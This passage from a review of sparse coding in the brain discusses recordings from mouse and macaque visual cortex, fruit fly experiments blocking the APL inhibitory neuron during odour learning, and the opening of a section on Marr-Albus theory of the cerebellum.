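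### Experience and selectivity in mice

Later studies of mice have found changes with experience that look more favourable to sparse coding. In *Experience-Dependent Specialization of Receptive Field Surround for Selective Coding of Natural Scenes*, Pecka, Han and colleagues (2014) recorded single neurons in anaesthetised mice while showing a natural movie inside the receptive field, with or without more of the movie around it. Adding the surround reduced firing by 35% in mice whose eyes had opened one to five days earlier, and by 72% in mature mice. It raised lifetime sparseness by 3.0% in the young mice and 7.5% in the mature ones.

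In mature mice, a natural surround also raised lifetime sparseness about twice as much as a scrambled one (7.5% versus 3.7%). The difference was not significant in young mice or in mature mice raised in the dark. Visual experience therefore seems to tune surround effects to natural scenes, although Pecka and colleagues note that darkness may simply delay development.

These results don't directly contradict the ferret study, because they concern how much the surround changes a neuron's responses, whereas Berkes and colleagues measured the overall sparseness of activity at each age. A cortex could develop stronger surround suppression while becoming more active overall.

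Activity can also become sparser for reasons unrelated to representing images. Wosniack, Kirchner and colleagues (2021) modelled the bursts of activity that sweep through mouse V1 before the eyes open, in *Adaptation of spontaneous activity in the developing visual cortex*. In their model, bursts involving nearly all the neurons become weaker when recent activity has been high. This helps connections from the eye form an orderly map and, as a by-product, makes activity sparser over time. They also found evidence of the same adaptation in recordings from young mice.

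In *Development of natural scene representation in primary visual cortex*, Kowalewski, Kauttonen and colleagues (2020) compared awake mice raised in normal light with awake mice raised in the dark. About two-thirds of neurons in both groups responded to at least one of 80 images. But neurons in the dark-reared mice were less selective among natural scenes, and a decoder identified the scenes less accurately from their activity.

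Some of the dark-reared mice then lived in normal light as adults, typically for about a month. Their neurons' selectivity for natural scenes was no longer significantly different from that of normally reared mice, but natural scenes still could not be decoded as accurately from their activity. Neurons in normally reared mice tended to respond more strongly to natural scenes than to gratings, and Kowalewski and colleagues traced the remaining deficit to the late-exposed mice not having fully developed this preference. Across all the animals, decoding was better in those with a stronger preference for natural scenes.

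## How many visual neurons respond to a natural image

Large recordings can show how many V1 neurons respond when an animal looks at a picture, but researchers have reached opposite conclusions. In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found strong responses in about one neuron in 200. However, the review *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* cites recent studies of mice and monkeys that suggest V1 responses are neither sparse nor low-dimensional. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study counted as a response and which neurons it could detect.

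### Half a percent of neurons in macaques

Tang and colleagues recorded from 1,225 neurons in one awake macaque and 982 in another, all in layer 2 of V1, close to the surface of the cortex. The neurons carried a protein that glows more brightly when a cell fires and calcium enters it. The monkeys held their gaze still while 2,250 natural images appeared for one second each, and they saw the whole set three times.

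A neuron counted as responding strongly to an image if its response was more than half of its own largest response to any of the images. On average, 6.0 neurons (0.49%) in the first monkey and 4.1 (0.42%) in the second responded strongly to each image. The average neuron responded strongly to 0.49% of the images in the first monkey and 0.41% in the second. With this measure the two averages have to match, because both are the number of strong responses (about 13,500 in the first monkey) divided by the number of neuron-image pairs (about 2.76 million). Tang and colleagues nevertheless took the match as a sign that population sparseness and lifetime sparseness go together.

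The 0.5% includes only neurons that fired above half their own peak rates, so other neurons may also have been active. A cell that peaks at 80 spikes per second doesn't count when it fires at 35, but one that peaks at 10 does count when it fires at 6. In principle, all the other neurons could have been firing at just under half their peak rates without changing the figure.

The figure also depends on the number of images. A larger set is more likely to include one that evokes an unusually strong response from a neuron, which raises the threshold that its other responses must exceed. If a neuron's responses follow an exponential distribution, about 6% of them will exceed half the largest in a set of 200 images, but only about 2% will in a set of 2,250. The macaque figure is well below 2%, so these neurons seem more selective than an exponential distribution implies. Tang and colleagues describe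 their result as a tenfold increase over the sparseness inferred from earlier recordings, but if the earlier studies used fewer images, the difference in set size could explain some of that increase.

Tang and colleagues also tested how much information the strong responses carry. A decoder took the responses from one showing of an image and picked the image, out of 2,250, with the most similar average responses in the other two showings. With all the responses, it was right 54% of the time for the first monkey and 38% for the second, compared with 0.04% for guessing. When they kept only the strongest 0.5% of responses and set the rest to zero, accuracy fell to 28% and 21%, about half the accuracy with all the responses. Removing the strongest 0.5% instead also cut accuracy by about half.

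Weaker responses matter too. To reach 99% of its full accuracy, the decoder needed the top 40% of responses in the first monkey and the top 30% in the second. But the weaker responses were of little use on their own, and accuracy fell almost to zero without the top 5%. The removal procedure may exaggerate this drop, because a response close to the cutoff can be kept in one showing of an image, as one of the largest remaining values, and set to zero in the next.

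The "top 0.5%" in the decoding test and the 0.5% in the original count are different sets of responses. The decoding test ranked responses by absolute size, whereas the count compared each response with the neuron's own peak. When Tang and colleagues ranked responses relative to each neuron's peak, the decoder needed the top 1.5% to reach half of its full accuracy.

They consider their result consistent with Lennie's energy estimate. But Lennie's estimate is of a limit on the total number of spikes, and counting neurons relative to each one's own peak response doesn't measure that total.

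### About 20 cells per image in mice

In *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, Yoshida and Ohki (2020) used a different criterion in mouse V1. They counted a neuron as responding if its activity differed significantly from the level just before the image appeared and its calcium signal rose by more than 10%. The main experiment showed 200 images to anaesthetised mice, and a typical recording covered 560 neurons. The table gives the median across recordings.

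| Share of neurons | Anaesthetised mice | Awake mice |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a given image, with a rise of more than 10% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Responding to a given image, with no minimum rise | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Responding to at least one image | 85% | 82% |

About 14 of 560 neurons responded to a typical image, but most neurons responded to at least one image. Moving gratings, by contrast, activated 12.5% of neurons per direction in the anaesthetised mice, but only 49% across all eight directions. A neuron that does not respond to gratings may therefore still respond to a more complex stimulus.

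The same recordings look much less sparse by the Treves-Rolls measure. Population sparseness was 0.36, whereas it would be about 0.98 if 2.5% of the neurons responded equally and the rest did not respond. Many small responses that do not meet the criterion must therefore contribute to the measured activity.

Yoshida and Ohki then tried to reconstruct each picture from the neurons' responses. They described the images using 1,248 features, each a small striped pattern with a particular position, size and orientation, and estimated the strength of each feature from a weighted sum of responses. For images that activated at least ten cells, they added neurons in order, starting with the most responsive, and found that the reconstruction was best with about 20 cells. The reconstructions were rough and captured coarse structure much better than fine detail. When all neurons contributed, the typical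 correlation between the pixels of the original and the reconstruction was about 0.33.

Adding the remaining neurons made the reconstructions slightly worse, probably because the decoder could not learn good weights for hundreds of noisy cells from the available data. The extra neurons can't have removed information, because an ideal decoder could ignore them. The decline is therefore not strong support for Yoshida and Ohki's suggestion that later brain areas would do best to collect only the activity of highly responsive neurons. It also doesn't contradict the macaque result, where weak responses helped a decoder choose among known images, because reconstructing a new image is a different task.

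The code was also somewhat redundant. Leaving out the most responsive cell typically reduced reconstruction quality by only about 5%. The set of active cells varied considerably between showings of the same image, but the reconstruction varied much less because several cells with overlapping preferences covered each part of the image.

This offers a small test of sparse coding. In the earlier two-unit example, the better-matching unit silenced the other. If cells with similar preferences compete in this way, one should tend to be quiet on showings when the other is active. Yoshida and Ohki found that the fluctuations of such cells were almost unrelated, with a typical correlation of 0.03. This result isn't decisive, because fluctuations in shared input would raise the correlation and could hide some competition.

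### How the responses vary together

A count of responding neurons does not show how much their responses overlap. Stringer and colleagues (2019) studied this overlap in awake mice, recording about 10,000 V1 neurons at a time while the animals saw 2,800 natural images. They applied principal component analysis to the neurons' responses, so each component is a pattern of activity across neurons. The variance spectrum lists the components' variances from largest to smallest.

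If the neurons were uncorrelated and equally variable, every component would have the same variance. Such a code has no redundancy between neurons, so it can carry the most information. In a low-dimensional code, a few components would carry nearly all the variance. Stringer and colleagues found that the variance of the nth component was roughly proportional to 1/n, so the tenth component had about a tenth of the variance of the first. The table shows the share of the total variance that the leading components would hold in each case, assuming 10,000 components.

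| Components | Uncorrelated neurons | 1/n spectrum | Ten equal dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 0.1% | 30% | 100% |
| First 100 | 1% | 53% | 100% |
| First 1,000 | 10% | 76% | 100% |

The 1/n spectrum is thus far from both extremes. A few components are large, but hundreds of smaller ones still matter. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, describe Stringer and colleagues' proposal that V1 spreads its activity over as many dimensions as it can while keeping the code smooth, meaning that similar images evoke similar responses. If the variances fell more slowly than 1/n, the small components would together have so much influence that a tiny change in the image could produce a very different response.

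Pospisil and Pillow reanalysed the same recordings and came to a different conclusion. They showed in simulations that the original method underestimates how fast the variances fall, especially when noise and signal vary along different directions. Using a new method, they estimated that the variances fall slowly over roughly the first ten components, in proportion to 1/n^0.5, and then faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.2.

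The first ten components held about 30% of the variance, as they would with a 1/n spectrum, but 357 components were enough for 75% of the variance, compared with 902 for a 1/n spectrum. The journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), calls the representation "substantially lower-dimensional" than earlier work had suggested. The representation still has hundreds of dimensions, but it no longer appears to lie exactly at the limit of smoothness.

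The shape of the spectrum is not settled. *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals* used another method and reported a power law across more than 1,000 dimensions in both mice and humans. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found a decay close to 1/n in macaques, but used data from only 166 neurons.

We can't tell from any of these spectra whether the code is sparse. Independent, equally variable neurons have a flat spectrum whether each responds to 1% of images or to half. Rotating a sparse code into a dense one also leaves the spectrum unchanged. But the mouse data are evidence against a stronger idea often linked to sparse coding, that V1 removes as much redundancy between neurons as it can.

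### Neurons excited by one feature and suppressed by another

Electrode recordings suggest that individual neurons respond less sparsely. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) analysed spikes from 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in V4, a later visual area whose neurons respond to more complex shapes, textures and colours. To cover far more images than a monkey could view, they trained neural networks, which they call "digital twins", to predict each neuron's response to a picture. They kept the 443 V1 and 205 V4 neurons that the models predicted well enough and calculated their predicted responses to 1.2 million images.

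Karantzas and colleagues measured lifetime sparseness by skewness, which is zero when responses are spread symmetrically around their average and high when a few are far above the rest. The neurons formed a continuum from sparse to non-sparse. Using a skewness of 2, that of an exponential distribution, as a practical cutoff, the researchers classed 315 of the V1 neurons (71%) and 168 of the V4 neurons (82%) as non-sparse.

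The non-sparse neurons tended to fire more even when the screen was blank, so an image could lower their firing as well as raise it. Suppose three images change a neuron's input by enough to add 10 spikes per second, add none, or remove 10. If the neuron is silent at rest, it fires at 10, 0 and 0 spikes per second, and the skewness of its responses is 0.71. With a baseline of 10, it would fire at 20, 10 and 0, and the skewness would be zero.

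For many of the non-sparse neurons, the images with the lowest predicted responses resembled one another, as did those with the highest. A V1 neuron might fire more for edges of one orientation and width, and fire below its baseline rate for a different orientation, width or texture. In V4, the opposing features included different contours, textures and combinations of colours. Standard models of V1 cells did not reproduce this pattern. In a simulated simple cell, the least effective images had the same orientation as the most effective ones, with light and dark shifted. In a simulated complex cell, which responds to an edge wherever it falls in the receptive field, the least effective images had nothing in common.

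Karantzas and colleagues found the same continuum and the same pairs of opposing features in recordings from 598 neurons in mouse V1 and 476 in two neighbouring areas.

These findings depend heavily on the models, because the monkeys never saw most of the images in the analysis. In one check using test images they did see, the image with the lowest predicted response for a non-sparse neuron usually evoked a recorded response below baseline. A second, separately trained set of models also gave similar predictions about which images were most and least effective. Predicted and recorded skewness correlated at 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4, so the models capture the general range of sparseness better than the exact value for any one neuron.

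Karantzas and colleagues suggest that broadly tuned neurons could still form a sparse population if different neurons are active for different images. They add that an image might also keep total activity low by exciting some neurons and suppressing others. But if every neuron responds to half of the images, then on average half of the neurons respond to each image, so the population can be sparse only if the broadly tuned neurons are a minority. For example, if 5 neurons in 100 respond to half of the images and the other 95 respond to 0.5% of them, an average image activates about 3 neurons in 100.

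### What each method misses

Electrode recordings could misrepresent such a mixed population, because electrodes detect neurons by their spikes and can easily miss cells that rarely fire. If an electrode picked up only the five broadly tuned neurons in the example, half of the recorded neurons would respond to an average image, although the true figure is 3%. The same bias could make non-sparse neurons look more common in the macaque recordings than they really are. In the mouse recordings, Karantzas and colleagues used only neurons that fired reliably while the animals viewed images, which also favours active cells.

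Results from a method that doesn't need neurons to fire frequently support this concern. Tang and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador, who attached a fine glass pipette to one neuron at a time in the auditory cortex of awake animals. Most of the neurons were silent most of the time, and fewer than 2% fired more than 20 spikes per second in response to natural sounds.

Calcium imaging has nearly the opposite problem. The signal that Tang and colleagues used tracks firing rates well between 10 and 150 spikes per second but can miss activity below 10. A neuron that goes from 2 spikes per second to 8 may appear silent, and a drop from 8 to 2, the kind of suppression Karantzas and colleagues describe, may also go undetected. Tang and colleagues chose the half-peak criterion partly because errors at low rates affect it less than they affect the Treves-Rolls measure. Some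 other calcium indicators stop brightening above 60 to 80 spikes per second, which flattens the strongest responses and makes activity look less sparse than it is.

The percentage also depends on which cells are counted. Many of the macaque neurons were too dim at rest to identify by eye, so Tang and colleagues located them by their responses to the images. Their total therefore left out neurons that never responded, and including those would have lowered the 0.5% figure further. Yoshida and Ohki located cells mainly by their appearance, so their totals include unresponsive neurons.

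The studies also sampled different depths. Tang and colleagues mostly imaged cells 0.16 to 0.18 millimetres below the surface, while Yoshida and Ohki imaged cells at 0.26 to 0.45 millimetres in a much thinner cortex. Karantzas and colleagues recorded from a range of depths in macaque cortex by inserting probes at right angles to its surface. If neurons in deeper layers are more broadly tuned, "super-sparse" could accurately describe layer 2 but not V1 as a whole. Recording from several layers in the same animals, with the same images and criterion, would test this.

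Finally, conclusions about sparseness can depend on how baseline activity is treated. *Sereno's findings suggest the brain isn't as efficient as we may think*, from Purdue University, describes a study in which Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno compared responses to different stimuli across seven areas of macaque cortex, including V1. If each stimulus activated a different random set of neurons, the average correlation between population responses would be zero. In their data it ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. Their model suggests that the correlations are high mainly because some neurons fire much more than others whatever the stimulus. By a standard measure, activity is then concentrated in a few neurons for every image, but they are largely the same neurons each time. Lehky and colleagues call this "pseudosparse" coding.

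Calcium studies usually measure changes from baseline, which removes most of this constant pattern. In Yoshida and Ohki's data, the sets of neurons responding to two different images overlapped by only 5.4%. A linear readout can cancel a constant pattern, so the high correlations it produces matter less for linear readout than for the argument from energy.

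## Odour learning in the fruit fly when sparse activity is disrupted

The studies of visual cortex measured sparse activity, but none changed it to see whether the animal learned better or worse. Researchers can do that experiment in fruit flies, because a single inhibitory neuron on each side of the brain helps keep the flies' code for smells sparse.

### From a dense code to a sparse one

Smell receptor neurons send their signals to 51 clusters of connections called glomeruli. Projection neurons carry the signals on to the mushroom body, where flies store odour memories. The code is dense up to this point, since many projection neurons respond to most odours. The projection neurons connect to about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain, although the number varies. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* reports 1,917 on one side of one fly's brain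 and about 2,600 on each side of another's.

Caron and colleagues (2013) found that each Kenyon cell receives input from an apparently random combination of glomeruli. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022) mapped the wiring in electron microscope images of a whole fly brain and found that it isn't entirely random, because projection neurons that respond to food odours connect preferentially to certain types of Kenyon cell. Prisco, Deimel and colleagues (2021), in *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity*, report that each Kenyon cell receives six to eight inputs on average and fires only when more than half of them are active together.

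A threshold like this can make the code sparser, but how much sparser depends on how many projection neurons the odour activates. Suppose a Kenyon cell has seven inputs and fires when at least four are active. If an odour activates 20% of projection neurons, about 3% of Kenyon cells fire. If it activates 30%, about 13% fire, and if it activates half, half of the Kenyon cells fire. The anterior paired lateral neuron (APL) makes the code less dependent on the strength of the odour. Kenyon cells excite APL, and it inhibits nearly all of them in return, so stronger activity brings stronger inhibition. In *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*, Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014) write that any given odour activates about 5% to 10% of Kenyon cells, and those cells fire only a few spikes.

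Memories form at the connections from Kenyon cells to the mushroom body's output neurons. If a fly smells an odour while receiving an electric shock, dopamine changes the output connections of the Kenyon cells active at that moment. Another odour will then trigger the same learned response if it activates enough of the same cells. A less sparse code should therefore make flies confuse similar odours but not dissimilar ones.

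### Blocking APL

Lin and colleagues tested this prediction by blocking APL's output. They used a mutant protein that has no effect at 21°C but above about 30°C stops a neuron from sending signals. Their genetic method randomly put the protein into both APL neurons, one or neither. Experimental and control flies were therefore otherwise genetically alike, and the researchers learned which group a fly belonged to only by dissecting its brain after the test.

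They first used calcium imaging to see how the block affected the code. Across seven odours, Kenyon cell responses became broader, population sparseness fell, and responses to different odours became more alike. Lin and colleagues analysed the images pixel by pixel and did not count individual cells. *Conflicting adaptations in an inhibitory feedback circuit* (Bergmann, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used these results to set up a model, which assumed that an odour activates 10% of Kenyon cells with inhibition and 20% without it. At those levels, the code would stay fairly sparse without inhibition, but overlap would grow faster than activity. The number of cells each odour activates would double from 200 to 400, while the number shared by two unrelated odours would rise from about 20 to about 80.

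In the learning test, the similar odours were two mixtures of isoamyl acetate and ethyl butyrate, in ratios of 4:1 and 1:4. The dissimilar odour was δ-decalactone, which evokes a total of 286 spikes per second across 24 types of receptor neuron, compared with about 2,000 for each of the other two chemicals. Each fly first chose between two odours flowing in from opposite ends of a chamber 5 centimetres long. It then received shocks while smelling the 4:1 mixture for one minute. Five minutes later it chose again between that mixture and the other odour, and its score was the increase in time spent on the unpunished side. To make the task harder, Lin and colleagues did not present the unpunished odour during training.

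The table shows the effects of blocking both APL neurons.

| Measurement | 4:1 mixture and 1:4 mixture | 4:1 mixture and δ-decalactone |
|---|---|---|
| Sparseness of each response | Fell for both | Fell for the mixture only |
| Correlation between the two responses | Rose | No significant change |
| Learning to tell the odours apart | Impaired | No significant change |

At 21°C, flies with the mutant protein learned both tasks as well as flies without it. Flies with APL blocked on only one side of the brain did slightly worse with the similar odours, but the difference was not statistically significant. Flies with both APL neurons blocked also learned normally with another dissimilar pair, 3-octanol and 4-methylcyclohexanol.

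### Lost sparseness or lost separation

These results match the prediction. They are also evidence against a general failure of memory, because the same flies could still learn to avoid a punished odour when the other odour was very different. The results suggest that the similarity between responses matters more than sparseness itself. The response to the punished mixture became less sparse in both tasks, but learning suffered only when that response also became more like the response to the other odour. Lin and colleagues conclude that sparse coding helps only to the extent that it makes responses less alike, which is what French found in networks that learned one set of items after another.

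Blocking APL has other effects that might contribute. It makes Kenyon cells' calcium responses two to three times as large, and could also change their timing or make them noisier. Telling similar odours apart is the harder task, so a mild impairment of any kind might show up there first.

APL also evens out the strength of responses to different odours. Prisco and colleagues found that 3-octanol excites projection neurons more strongly than 4-methylcyclohexanol does, but the two evoke responses of about the same size where Kenyon cells receive their input. Without APL, a strong odour could activate far more Kenyon cells than a weak one. This effect probably doesn't explain the failure with the two mixtures, because their ingredients excite receptor neurons about equally.

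Lin and colleagues acknowledge that an effect unrelated to sparseness remains possible. A conclusive test would directly activate chosen sets of Kenyon cells, varying the size and overlap of the sets, but they considered this beyond the technology of the time.

*Induction of aversive learning through thermogenetic activation of Kenyon cell ensembles*, published the same year, describes a simpler experiment of this kind. Researchers put heat-activated channels into some of a fly's Kenyon cells, so that warmth could activate them in place of an odour, and paired the warmth with shocks. Flies with about 116 such cells changed their temperature preference after training, but flies with about 76 did not. Learning therefore seems to need a minimum number of active cells. Each fly had only one set of these cells, so the experiment can't show what happens when two sets overlap.

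### Why the code is not sparser

If overlap causes confusion, an even sparser code might seem better. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* considers the extreme case of a local code, in which the fly would miss an odour whenever its one Kenyon cell failed to respond. Real Kenyon cells do sometimes fail, and simulations cited in the review suggest that responses vary more from one occasion to the next when fewer than 10% of cells are active. Flies also need to recognise an odour whose mixture of chemicals has changed slightly, and overlap helps with that. (A model discussed in the next section puts the best coding level for sorting odours into categories below 0.1.)

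Cells that respond to an odour unreliably may help distinguish similar odours. *Effects of stochastic coding on olfactory discrimination in flies and mice* reports a continuum from cells that respond to an odour every time to cells that respond only occasionally. The reliable cells quickly separate dissimilar odours, but similar odours activate many of the same ones. The unreliable cells overlap less for similar odours, so they carry information that the reliable cells lack, though in simulations this helps only after extended training. The usual figure of 5% to 10% counts only reliable cells, so it leaves out much of this activity.

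### When less inhibition improves learning

Five years before Lin and colleagues' experiment, Liu and Davis reported that flies learned better when APL made less GABA, its inhibitory transmitter. Other researchers later found that reducing GABA in this way also increased Kenyon cells' responses to odours. If sparse activity helps learning, weaker inhibition should not have improved it.

The two experiments used different odours and manipulations of different strength. Liu and Davis used 3-octanol and 4-methylcyclohexanol, which flies can tell apart even with APL fully blocked. Lowering GABA production also weakens inhibition much less than blocking APL does. When Lin and colleagues lowered GABA production in APL alone, Kenyon cell responses rose modestly in one branch of the mushroom body and not in another. Population sparseness did not change, and responses to the two similar mixtures became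 slightly less correlated. So in the flies that learned better, Kenyon cells were probably somewhat more active but their code was no less sparse. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger responses make a memory easier to retrieve, as long as too many cells don't respond.

Another problem with the GABA studies is that the genetic tool Liu and Davis used affects about 60% of projection neurons as well as APL, and a few of those projection neurons also make GABA. But the suggestion that weaker inhibition can help learning fits what happens in normal flies. In *Fruit flies can learn non-elemental olfactory discriminations*, Durrieu, Wystrach and colleagues (2020) cite evidence that dopamine neurons signalling punishment suppress APL, and that APL responds less to an odour after the fly has learned to associate it with shock. Inhibition therefore seems to weaken during learning, which would be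 odd if the circuit's main purpose were to keep activity as sparse as possible.

In 2012, Wu, Ren and colleagues found that weakening APL's inhibition by lowering its GABA production prevented flies from learning that the safe and punished odours had been swapped. Lin and colleagues think this happened because the first memory was too strong.

### Larvae

In *Functional architecture of reward learning in mushroom body extrinsic neurons*, Saumweber, Rohwedder and colleagues (2018) found that silencing APL impaired fly larvae's ability to learn to associate a single odour with sugar. It didn't change the larvae's untrained preferences for the odour or for sugar. The researchers suggest that even this simple task requires some discrimination, because a larva must tell the odour apart from everything else it senses during training.

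That explanation would reconcile the larvae with the adults, but it is hard to test with these data because Saumweber and colleagues inferred the loss of sparseness from what APL does in the circuit. The larval circuit also differs from the adult one. Masuda-Nakagawa, Ito and colleagues (2014) reported in *A single GABAergic neuron mediates feedback of odor-evoked signals* that APL is the only source of GABA in the region where larval Kenyon cells receive their input. Silencing APL may therefore disrupt Kenyon cell activity more severely in larvae than in adults. The methods differed too, as Saumweber and colleagues used a channel that silences APL continuously rather than only during a test.

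Activating APL also impaired learning, whether the researchers did it only during training or only during the test. In adults, strong activation of APL almost completely suppresses Kenyon cells' odour responses, so the larvae may have had hardly any odour signal to learn from. The impairment fits the theory that a code can be too sparse as well as too dense, but this lack of signal could also explain it.

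### Mixtures and their ingredients

Durrieu and colleagues gave adult flies a version of the XOR problem. The flies received shocks with odour A and with odour B, but not with a mixture of the two. A fly that simply added the two signals would treat the mixture as twice as dangerous as either odour alone.

After one round of training, flies preferred the punished single odours to the safe mixture, but after five rounds they preferred the mixture. With a second pair of odours, they showed no preference after one round and preferred the mixture after five. The flies still avoided the mixture when the alternative was an unfamiliar odour, though less strongly after five rounds than after one. They had therefore not learned to treat the mixture as an entirely new smell.

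Kenyon cells could supply the necessary combination. A cell that needs four active inputs might receive two from neurons that respond to odour A and two from neurons that respond to odour B, and so fire only for the mixture. Inhibition could also help, because the extra activity from adding B can silence some of the cells that fire for A alone, making the mixture less like A. Without inhibition, adding B can only add excitation, so every Kenyon cell that fires for A alone also fires for the mixture.

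Some evidence for this comes from honeybees. Durrieu and colleagues cite experiments in which bees given drugs that blocked inhibitory feedback to the mushroom body could learn simple discriminations but not this one. They propose that APL has the same role in flies, but they did not manipulate it in their own experiments.

### Few inputs per cell

Inhibition is one way to control overlap, and wiring is another. In 2017, Litwin-Kumar and colleagues calculated how many inputs a cell should have in circuits that spread signals from a small layer over a much larger one. They judged each arrangement by the dimension of the resulting code, roughly the number of independent ways in which its activity can vary. For M equally variable cells,

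dimension = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ²)

where ρ² is the average squared correlation between pairs of cells. With 2,000 uncorrelated cells, the dimension is 2,000. If pairs typically have a correlation of 0.1, it falls to about 95, and at 0.2 it is only about 25. Even weak correlations therefore waste most of a large layer, and more dimensions make it easier for a linear readout to give different odours different meanings.

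Shared inputs are a major source of correlation between cells. Two cells that each sample seven of 51 glomeruli at random share about 14% of their inputs, while two that each sample 25 share about half. Having too few inputs is also a problem, because many cells then duplicate each other. With one input each, 2,000 cells can only copy 51 signals, and with two inputs each, there are only 1,275 possible pairs. With six inputs there are about 18 million combinations, so two cells rarely have the same set. Beyond that point, extra inputs add overlap with little benefit.

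Litwin-Kumar and colleagues found that the dimension is highest when each cell receives about as many inputs as real Kenyon cells do, and they found the same for granule cells in the cerebellum. They kept the coding level fixed as they varied the wiring, so the benefit came from lower correlations, not sparser activity. Cayco-Gajic and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their model of the cerebellum. However, the result depends on the input connections being fixed or random. When learning can adjust those connections toward the correct answers, dense wiring is better.

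In *Input density tunes Kenyon cell sensory responses in the Drosophila mushroom body*, Ahmed, Rajagopalan and colleagues (2023) changed the wiring of the mushroom body in living flies by altering its development. Kenyon cells with more inputs became less selective, their responses to different odours overlapped more, and the flies became worse at telling odours apart. Changing the number of Kenyon cells did not affect how selective they were. Flies with fewer Kenyon cells could still make simple discriminations, and flies with extra cells did better than normal flies.

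This experiment supports Lin and colleagues' conclusion because it increased the overlap between odour responses and worsened discrimination without blocking APL. It also separates the size of a layer from the selectivity of its cells, two features that usually go together. But it doesn't separate sparseness from correlation, because extra inputs make a Kenyon cell more likely to reach its threshold and also give it more inputs in common with its neighbours.

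The number of inputs each Kenyon cell receives seems to depend mainly on the Kenyon cell itself. *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body* reports that removing 90% of the projection neurons halved the number of their connection sites, but Kenyon cells still grew the usual number of claw-shaped endings for receiving input. Development thus preserves the sparse wiring despite large changes in the number of cells.

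### Whether the circuit restores its level of activity

Neurons can also compensate for changes in activity, so long-lasting manipulations are risky to interpret. Greenin‐Whitehead, Rozenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Ectopic sodium channel expression decreases excitability of Drosophila Kenyon cells*, added a bacterial sodium channel commonly used to make neurons more active. In Kenyon cells it instead suppressed spikes and prevented flies from learning to avoid an odour, and the cells made fewer of their own sodium channels. After adult flies had carried the channel for four days, calcium signals in parts of the Kenyon cells returned to normal, but spiking and learning did not.

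Calcium imaging alone would have suggested that those cells had recovered. This finding is more of a concern for studies that alter neurons for days or throughout development than for the main experiment of Lin and colleagues, who heated flies for only 15 minutes before testing them.

If the circuit regulates its activity to keep it sparse, that activity should return to normal after a disturbance. Bergmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which Kenyon cells compensated for too little activity by increasing their odour responses after prolonged inhibition by APL. To test whether the cells also compensate for too much activity, the researchers put heat-activated channels into them and kept the flies at 31°C for 24 hours.

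Two opposing changes followed. Kenyon cells made fewer sodium channels and became harder to excite, as expected if they were compensating for too much activity. But APL became less sensitive to Kenyon cells, so it inhibited them less. Kenyon cell responses to odours did not consistently fall, and in one part of the mushroom body they rose. The loss of excitation became obvious only when the researchers temporarily blocked APL, because the overactivated Kenyon cells then responded much less than normal ones. In a model of the circuit, reducing both excitation and inhibition could raise, lower or preserve Kenyon cell activity, depending on the balance between the two.

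Kenyon cells don't consistently return to a target level of activity after overactivation, unlike the neurons in Zylberberg and DeWeese's model. APL's activity did return to normal, which suggests that individual neurons regulate themselves even when this disturbs the rest of the circuit. Bergmann and colleagues note that the mushroom body probably never evolved to cope with such an unnatural disturbance, so it may still correct smaller ones. They measured the size of odour responses rather than the share of cells that responded, so the coding level could have risen or fallen.

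## Dense activity in the cerebellum and when sparse codes generalise worse

The fly's mushroom body resembles a much larger circuit in vertebrates, the cerebellum, which helps make movements accurate and well timed. Both circuits spread their input over a large layer of small cells, and in both, learning changes the connections from that layer to a few output cells. In the classic theory of the cerebellum, the large layer is sparsely active, as it is in the fly. Since 2017, however, several groups have recorded dense activity there, and theorists have worked out which tasks suit a sparse code and which suit a dense one.

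### The Marr-Albus theory

Most signals enter the cerebellum along mossy fibres, which excite granule cells. *Recent advances in understanding the mechanisms of cerebellar granule cell development* (Lackey, Heck and Sillitoe, 2018) describes granule cells as 5 to 10 micrometres across, with about four short branches that each receive one input. They make up roughly half of the brain's neurons. Their output fibres run to the Purkinje cells, which provide the only output of the cerebellar cortex. In the cat, about 7,000 mossy fibres feed the roughly 200,000 granule cells that connect to a single Purkinje cell, according to *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* (Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues, 2023).

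David Marr (1969) and James Albus (1971) each proposed that this expansion lets a Purkinje cell learn a response to one situation without disturbing what it has learned about others. If a granule cell fires only when several of its inputs are active together, it represents a combination, such as a certain arm position along with a certain sound. There are about 100 trillion ways to choose four inputs from 7,000, so two granule cells will rarely have the same set. The Purkinje cell acts as a linear readout of this layer. A separate input called a climbing fibre signals errors, and the connections from recently active granule cells then change. If each situation activates its own small set of granule cells, learning about different situations changes different connections.

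Marr expected fewer than one granule cell in 20 to be active in any 50 milliseconds, and Albus suggested 1% or less. Later theory supported low activity, but not the lowest possible. Chun and Lee (2023), in *Sparsity-depth Tradeoff in Infinitely Wide Deep Neural Networks*, credit Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014) with showing that a sparse expansion makes categories easier to tell apart by reducing the overlap between them and the variation within them. But extremely sparse codes are sensitive to noise. Suppose the drives to the granule cells follow a bell curve, and a noisy version of an input produces drives that correlate at 0.9 with the originals. The noisy version activates about 86% of the same cells if half of the layer responds, but only about 64% if 5% responds.

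### Recordings of granule cells

For decades, nobody could test these numbers properly because granule cells are tiny and tightly packed. Aleksandra Badura explained in a PsyPost report that earlier researchers measured electrical signals, often in anaesthetised animals. In 2017, four groups published calcium imaging from large numbers of granule cells in awake animals.

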